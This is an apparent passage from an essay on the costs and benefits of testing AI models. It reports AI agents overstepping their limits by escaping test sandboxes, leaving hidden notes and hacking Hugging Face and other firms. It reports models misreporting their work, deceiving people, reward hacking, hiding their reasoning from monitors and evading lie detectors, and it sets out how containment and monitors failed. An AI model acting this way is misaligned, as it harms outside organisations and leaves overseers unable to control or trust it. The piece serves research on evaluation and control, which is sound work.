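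Propensity tests can also stop separating models. After the summer's escape from a test environment, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0%, so a later model could do worse but not better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the opposite order from OpenAI's test in the AI Security Institute's simulations, where Sol completed supply-chain attacks in only 6.3% of runs. A developer whose own test has reached its limit may therefore learn more from a different test than from repeating its own.

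### Other uses for a result

A result that doesn't change the current release decision can still help set the prior for the next model, and a series of results shows how fast a capability is growing. If a test has no other use, the developer can usually run it after release and avoid the delay.

People outside the company may also act on a result, so counting only the developer's decision can undervalue a test. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and announced this the next day to alert the public and security researchers to a possible shift in what models could do. Even if OpenAI had already settled on its own safeguards, a bank or hospital could have responded by fixing its software sooner.

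Finally, the developer may be wrong about how it would respond to a test result. It makes the prediction before seeing the evidence, and it tends to imagine results like the last ones. After a clean result for one model, a bad result for its successor is hard to picture, particularly if the successor is a modest update.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. It had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. A forecaster might reasonably have expected the update to do as well on safety tests, and expected OpenAI to release it whatever the results because it was competing closely with Anthropic.

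On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its task and authorisation, and on how it told users about the work it had done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking the user's permission, and that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had and had not done.

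The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness (giving up or taking shortcuts when a task becomes difficult). Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also go beyond what it has permission to do. A test of task completion alone would have shown the improvement but not this risk.

The company was under pressure from several directions that week:

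- It was reviewing tens of thousands of possible security incidents, according to Mother Jones, and on the day of the announcement it apologised for its models' intrusion into Australian government websites in June.
- It had paused training on its most capable models after one of them got round a block on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. That model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.
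- Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards that a third party had approved.
- A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

Commercial pressure mostly favoured a release. OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away, and Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day of the announcement. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected cynics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out that talk of safety problems was by then unsettling investors.

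Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the tests influenced its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, because an injunction and a Senate hearing also gave it reasons to be careful, even with a model that tested well. The best evidence that the results mattered is that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while it was still under heavy scrutiny, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Since it was willing to release a new model then, it would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra if the tests had gone well.

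The result was also useful after the decision. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and planned to investigate what had caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI therefore gave up much less by holding back this version than it would have by abandoning the whole model.

OpenAI's standard is less clear. Jain described the bar as "extremely high" but gave no number. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the later model, but OpenAI never published its threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the difference was enough. Jackson agreed with the September decision but objected to a private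 company making it, since its competitors might choose differently.

### Committing to act on a result

A developer can make a test more valuable by deciding beforehand how to act on each result. In the release example, a commitment that raises the chance of acting on the 98% test from 50% to 90% increases the test's value from 12 to nearly 22, although the test is no more accurate. The commitment works because a developer will find it harder to explain away a bad result after agreeing in writing what would count as one.

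Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluator METR, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that people commonly explain dangerous-capability tests by saying they can set a threshold that triggers security measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simple version, an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, so a bad result has a consequence without anyone first having to argue for one.

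The committed response has to suit the test. In the earlier example, the strict test with 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity was worth 15.1 to a developer that used safeguards after a flag. To a developer that had promised to hold back every flagged model, the same test would be worth only 6, because most flagged models would be safe. A promise made years ahead is especially likely to be mismatched, since nobody yet knows how well the tests or the safeguards will work.

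A commitment also adds little if the developer can easily drop it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the new version moved away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In a reply to Karnofsky on LessWrong, a critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

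Anthropic's reason for keeping the power to revise has some merit, because a company that pauses when its competitors don't may lose its position without making the world much safer. But a developer that can revise its promise after seeing the result is in nearly the same situation as if it had made none. It can keep more of the test's value by promising a smaller step that makes sense whatever its competitors do, such as stronger security or a delay for outside review. It can also state from the start which actions by competitors would release it from the promise.

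## Accidents and other harm caused by testing

Besides costing money and causing delay, testing can speed up AI development or spread dangerous knowledge. It can also cause accidents, as became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic found that models they were testing for hacking skill had broken into real organisations' computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident happened during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the models off the internet.

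OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software and found that they could reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the service crashed on 4 July, security staff rebuilt it, but the leaders of that work did not know about the agents' notes, and testing then resumed.

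By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. Some were stuck on their tasks and looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the next few days, agents used the credentials and several previously unknown software flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.

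Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company began stopping the test runs, connected them to the break-in the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

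Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. *The New York Times* viewed the messages and reported on them in a story that DT Next republished. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously but needed to move faster.

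OpenAI's investigation supports the employees on the main point. The company already had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have given less warning, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident.

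### What other testers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after seeing signs that Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April.

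Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they had access without needing to break out, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In four runs of one test, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

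Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusions. The review came too late to prevent them, but it let the victims start repairing the damage.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

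In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, which seemed to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of one incident and made that evidence clearer, the model, Claude Mythos 5, usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

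The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident that month. It had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

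Meta disclosed a break-in on 5 August and Google disclosed three on 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular had run the tests in both cases. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

Such searches are possible only if testers keep good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a company buying a test should be able to ask months later whether its runs used a setup that turned out to be faulty.

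### Fewer tests or better contained ones

The accidents give some support to running fewer tests. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in ExploitGym, and each extra run gave a model another chance to escape. Some runs were also unlikely to teach OpenAI anything. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. These tasks also gave agents a reason to look for answers in other companies' systems.

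But cutting tests would not have removed the danger, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training. A developer that doesn't measure hacking skill also can't tell how strong its containment needs to be. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already given reason to expect models capable of such an attack. OpenAI had not strengthened its containment enough to match what tests had shown.

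Better containment would probably have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Both companies have made similar changes. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

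Anthropic paused both its own cybersecurity tests and those that outsiders ran on unreleased models. It had resumed both by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and had asked outside testers to follow several new practices:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
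- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- Tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that there is none.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

However, containment can fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic also found that the monitors it uses to review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

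Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Even so, the accidents are mainly a reason to contain these tests better and to drop runs that can't provide new information. A developer that can't yet contain a test can postpone it, as Anthropic did.

### Whether tests speed up AI development

A high score on a capability test may attract investors, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses shows developers what to improve. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, accepts that both effects are real but argues that sharing such information still lowers the risk from powerful AI. Paul Christiano then led the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, and wrote the essay at the team's request. The argument has five main premises:

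- Understanding what models can do greatly reduces risk. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Christiano guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.
- Published results speed up development only a little. Many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could, and progress also depended on chips, money and trained staff. Those who build models already know them well, so publication mostly informs outsiders.
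- Part of any speed-up is temporary, because investing today uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise have made later. Christiano guesses that gaining a day now through better agents gives back half a day later, but finds anything from 0 to 0.9 plausible.
- Extra time is worth more later, when researchers can study more dangerous models and governments are paying more attention. For technical safety work, Christiano guesses that a later day is worth about two of today's, and often much more.
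- Agents built from language models are a relatively safe form of powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read. Speeding up their development therefore does less harm.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, even without the premise about agents. The guesses about time alone make acceleration close to neutral, because a one-day speed-up loses a day now and returns half a day in a later period, when each day is worth twice as much. If a later day were worth three of today's, the speed-up would be a net gain of half a day at today's value. If only a fifth of a day came back, at double value, it would be a net loss of 0.6 days.

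Later events have counted most against the premise about agents. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking (earning rewards through shortcuts their developers did not intend). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely because they were trying to cheat on a test. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had objected in 2023 that companies would train agents on whole tasks instead of building them from readable steps, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good.

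Another objection concerns findings that others would soon make anyway. Christiano notes that several people independently discovered how to make models reason in steps within two months of GPT-3's release, which suggests that publishing one more finding changes little. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this kind of argument dangerous. It argues that a field picks up good ideas quickly only when well-informed people are working hard to find them, and that this is often not true of machine learning. If so, publishing a result could speed up progress more than Christiano assumes.

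In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether it should fund better measurements of what language models can do. Cotra wanted to avoid going ahead alone with something that most informed people would reject. Thirty replied:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
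| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The support was less confident than the totals suggest, because 11 of the 30 respondents felt torn or found the question complicated. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", thought tests had a good chance of creating a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding to a bad result. Cotra chose whom to ask, and Christiano was one of the respondents.

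Some people were more sceptical by February 2026, when *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026) opened an online discussion. One participant, Michael Dickens, considered faster development by far the biggest drawback of benchmarks. Dickens also doubted their main benefit, because people with power tend to ignore worrying results. Nick Laing expected that only an obvious leap in ability, or an event that affected the public, would ever cause alarm.

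Later events partly support Laing. OpenAI quarantined a model and delayed major training runs after a break-in rather than a high test score. But it cited the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger security. It later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Neither side of the debate has measured how much tests speed up development.

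Much of the harm that testing does by speeding up AI development comes from publishing results in a form that lets companies compete over them. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's team reported how many agents had completed each task, which made it harder to compare models. A developer that keeps its scores private doesn't attract investors with them, but it can still use them to improve its models.

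### Dangerous knowledge

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can produce something dangerous that remains after the test. If the model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the tester now has a working attack. If it writes correct instructions for making a pathogen, the test log now contains those instructions.

This material can leak. During the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Such a leak can also spoil the test for later models. Attackers target testers' own systems too. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

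Sometimes researchers create a dangerous model on purpose. To study the effects of cheating in training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy an automated grader. The experiment helped show that cheating in training can cause this behaviour, but a developer that makes such a model has to keep it secure.

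Testers can reduce these risks by reporting details privately to the people who can fix a problem. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of its software service, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Before publishing anything, AISI told the software platform GitHub what its agents had done there, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. In July, Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its incidents to protect the organisations involved.

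But too much secrecy would have hidden useful warnings. Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's public disclosure. According to Irregular, Meta's accident involved a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's models hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. A tester can usually announce that an accident has happened, and roughly why, without helping attackers much. It can still keep stolen credentials and unrepaired flaws private.

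### The break-even chance of an accident

To include accidents in the value of a test, a developer subtracts their expected cost. If L is the loss from an accident, including harm to outsiders, the test is worth running only if the chance of an accident is below:

p* = (EVSI − cost of the test) ÷ L

Only the chance of escape that the test adds should count, since the model might also escape during training or internal use. The next table gives the break-even chance in the release example, ignoring the test's other drawbacks. A loss of 2,000 is as bad as releasing a dangerous model without restrictions.

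| Loss from an accident | 98% test (worth 24) | 80% test (worth 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 | 1.2% | 0.085% |

The accident rates in these incidents differ greatly. Anthropic's first review found an intrusion in about one run in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, though it counted milder behaviour. If the 98% test takes 1,000 runs and accidents occur at Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.2%. The test is then worthwhile if the damage from an accident would be less than about 575. At AISI's rate, an accident would be almost certain, and the test would be worthwhile only if the total damage were below 24.

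The same method shows when better containment is worth a loss of accuracy. If an accident costs 500 and has a 4.2% chance of happening, the test with 98% sensitivity has a net value of only about 3. Suppose isolating the model cuts the chance of an accident to 0.42% but lowers the test's sensitivity to 95%. The test is then worth 18 before subtracting the expected cost of accidents and nearly 16 afterward, so the developer should accept the less accurate test.

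Acceleration and leaks add further expected losses to the calculation. If Christiano's guess of five to ten applied to the 98% test, acceleration would reduce the test's value by a tenth to a fifth, to between 19 and 22.

Past accident rates do not reliably predict the risk of the next test. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review came from the same test, so the runs were not independent. Rates also vary between models. At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

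## What happens after a test finds a problem

Even a safe and accurate test can backfire if the developer responds badly to the result. When a test shows that a model deceives users, the obvious response is to train the model until it passes. That may make the model honest or only teach it to deceive in ways the test misses. Good's theorem does not rule out the second outcome, because it assumes that testing does not change the facts, and retraining changes the model.

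### An example with visible and hidden faults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a developer's training runs produce a sound model, which always passes the test. Another 60% produce a model with a fault the test detects, and the remaining 20% produce one with a fault the test cannot detect.

If the developer discards every model that fails and starts over, the model it ends up with is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden fault. This raises the share of sound models from 20% to 50%. Since 40% of runs pass, the developer needs 2.5 runs on average.

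The developer could instead keep a faulty model and train it against the test until it passes. The result then depends on how many of the detectable faults the training actually fixes.

| Response | Sound | Detectable fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the first model untested | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Start afresh until a model passes | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Train against the test, half of the faults truly fixed | 50% | 0 | 50% |
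| Train against the test, no faults truly fixed | 20% | 0 | 80% |

The last row has no more faulty models than the first, but every fault is now hidden. This harm came from the developer's response to the result, not from the test itself. A developer that ran the same test and then started over would have done better than one that never tested. A developer that trusts the passing result will also take too few precautions, and running the same test again won't reveal the mistake.

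Here, 50% of the models that pass at the first attempt are sound, so retraining a flagged model is better than replacing it only if retraining has a more than 50% chance of truly fixing it.

The loss can be large. In the release example, suppose the developer uses the 98% test, retrains every flagged model until it passes, and then releases every model without restrictions. If retraining fixes none of the dangerous models, the expected value is −110, compared with 53 for skipping the test and releasing with safeguards. Retraining would have to fix about 79% of the flagged dangerous models to match skipping the test, and about 91% to match holding flagged models back.

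### Starting afresh or training against the test

The Alignment Forum essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that when a model fails a misalignment test, developers should try a new training idea rather than penalise failure during training. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Trying ideas at random until a model passes gives a 50% chance that the model is aligned. Penalising failure during training probably leaves that chance near 10% if a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass.

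The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. This works well because few people who don't speak French can do it. Advertising a large reward makes the test unreliable, because people who don't speak French will then look up the translation.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can make more models aligned. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates of aligned and misaligned models. Training on the test usually makes this ratio worse, but it may improve the odds before the test. In the essay's example, those odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds after a pass. If training made every model pass, the ratio would fall to 1, and training would have to raise the share of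 aligned models from 10% to 50% to give the same even odds. According to the reply, such gains are more plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake a pass and its values may still be easy to change.

Starting over is also expensive. It takes between five and six runs on average in the essay's example, and each run costs $10 billion in the reply's hypothetical. The runs aren't independent either, since the same people, data and methods tend to produce all of them.

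This dependence can greatly lower the chance that a model that passes is sound. Suppose the developer in the first example thinks its methods are equally likely to be good or bad. Good methods produce 40% sound models, 40% with detectable faults and 20% with hidden ones. Bad methods produce no sound models, 80% with detectable faults and 20% with hidden ones. The averages are the same as before, but starting over until a model passes now yields a sound model only a third of the time. If the first three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance that it is sound is only 18%, because three failures make it more likely that the methods are bad.

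Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends looking for the cause of a failure before retraining. The developer rewinds the later stages of training as far as necessary, changes whatever seems to have caused the problem, and tries again. For example, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and partly corrected it by adjusting the training methods. But each round favours models that can evade the tests. A developer with many good and varied tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without making them much less reliable, but a handful of rounds might be too many for one with only two or three tests.

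### What experiments have found

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes the best-known case of a fault becoming hidden. The model in the study cheated on coding tasks, for instance by making a program quit before any checks could run. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

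The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found suspicious reasoning. A limited amount of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped writing down its intentions, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested when training with a lie detector produces honesty rather than evasion. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on the internal activity of a small language model, then used it to help label examples for further training. The scheme gave a reward of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught.

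The trained model lied in 8% of its answers with a detector that originally caught 95% of lies, and in 93% with one that originally caught 57%. If the second detector had kept catching 57% of lies, the average reward for a lie would have been only 0.29, too low to make lying worthwhile. The model got more reward by learning which lies the detector missed. A stricter cut-off could still have caught many of those lies, but with more false alarms.

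Those results come from a method in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. A method that learns only from a fixed set of answers kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. Cundy and Gleave recommend both measures, along with a detector that catches over 90% of lies and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

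Keeping a monitor separate from training takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and a different error of this kind had already affected one of them.

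Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random samples of the reward system's input would probably have revealed the 8% error. If the reviewer recognised the problem on sight, the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The damage to current safety claims is limited, because Anthropic did not rely much on this reasoning in its risk report. But a developer can't tell which of its tests are still informative unless it knows what it has trained on.

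Training against bad behaviour can also appear to work without it being clear why. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models to reason about principles against covert action before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

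However, the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

#### Passing the test without a general improvement

Anthropic has measured how far such improvements extend beyond the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained it on similar scenarios in several ways:

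| Training data | Misbehaviour in the staged scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens (pieces of text) in which the assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the assistant also explaining its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the improved kind | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this training risky because it weakens their ability to detect misalignment without removing much of it. Training on a different set of just 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the staged scenarios and did better on a broader assessment. This suggests that a developer should use a failed test to learn what is wrong in general, then train on data that doesn't resemble the test.

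Fixing the problems found in one set of scenarios also leaves problems in others. After making substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic described new simulations in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy.

Some faults stay hidden until a prompt resembles the bad training data. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to format its answers like code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time.

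Researchers trained a model on insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it on up to 10,000 good conversations. The repaired model could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from coding, so passing those tests doesn't show that the fault has gone. Such repairs may still be worth making, because they often reduce bad behaviour even when the cues are present.

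#### Fixes that carry over

There is also good evidence that training can improve a model's underlying behavior, not just its test score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to correct ten faults in small models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, without ever seeing the test questions.

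For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not worked on. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using varied tests therefore seems to matter, since a trick that works on one may not work on the rest. The study did not check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, and it covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure.

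Some people worry that quietly fixing small failures removes the public warnings that might lead governments and companies to prepare for larger ones. The reply is that finding a problem early and making it public can give the same warning with less harm.

### Held-out tests and how they wear out

A held-out test is one that the developer doesn't use to train a model or to choose between versions of it, so that passing the test remains informative. Hiding the questions is not enough, because if the developer tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best, the test has influenced the final model even though nobody trained on it.

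In the release example, the 98% test misses one dangerous model in 50. Suppose the developer makes up to ten versions of a model, either all dangerous or all safe, and stops when one passes. If the test's errors are independent, dangerous versions have an 18% chance of getting one through, and the value of the test falls from 24 to about 8. If the developer treats the pass as though it came from a single attempt and releases without restrictions, the test is worth only 0.4.

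Chen and colleagues saw their AI agents exploit this kind of luck. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. To limit the problem, the researchers used the extra benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept a conversational audit, which had played no part in that choice, for the final check.

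A test that many developers share can become less informative in the same way. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition whose organisers warned of this risk. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Developers can learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score and use it to guide their next attempt.

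The danger grows when a test reports scores on many criteria instead of one. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculated how large a hidden test must be to stay accurate after k submissions in the worst case. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows with the logarithm of k. If the number of criteria also grows with the logarithm of k, the required size grows with the square root of k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

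They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmark reported an overall score only if it set a new record, the final entry falsely appeared to be the best in 49% of trials. When the benchmark reported the score on each task for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. Safety tests often report separate scores for many kinds of behaviour, so they could be vulnerable too.

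But these were deliberate attacks, and ordinary reuse has usually done less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 fairly small models on image and language tasks. They chose the best of 30 training settings in two ways, by scores on the final test and by scores on a separate set of questions, and compared the results. Using the final test inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 cases the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. One likely reason is that models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an extra version is less likely to get a higher score by luck than the ten-version example assumes.

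In the same study, training on a test was much worse than selecting with it. When the researchers trained models directly on the test questions, every model scored at least 98.9%, regardless of how well it could answer new questions. The mild results for selection are less reassuring for safety than for rankings. A release decision may depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, so a small inflation can matter even if every model keeps its rank.

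*LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that keeping a test private does not stop developers from trying many versions in private and reporting only the favourable results, and that outsiders find it harder to check a test they cannot see. A private test also still has to measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies and customers and found that private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

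### Delaying a test to save it

A held-out test becomes less informative with use, so a developer can have a good reason not to run it yet. Halfway through training, the developer may need only a rough idea of whether a change has helped, and a less valuable test can provide that. If it runs its best test then, staff who see the result will find it hard not to let it influence their later choices. Saving the test for the release decision keeps it informative when a mistake would do the most harm.

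Tests run only after training come too late to guide containment during it, and they may also miss faults that the training has hidden. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a finished model may show no visible trace of behaviour that testers could have detected partway through training.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by preparing several tests and using some of them early. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work. The developer can keep another test for the final model and decide in advance when to run it, who will see the result and how many attempts to allow. If the final model fails, the developer can investigate the cause and retrain, but then needs a fresh test to check the repair.

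## Why a company can gain from not knowing

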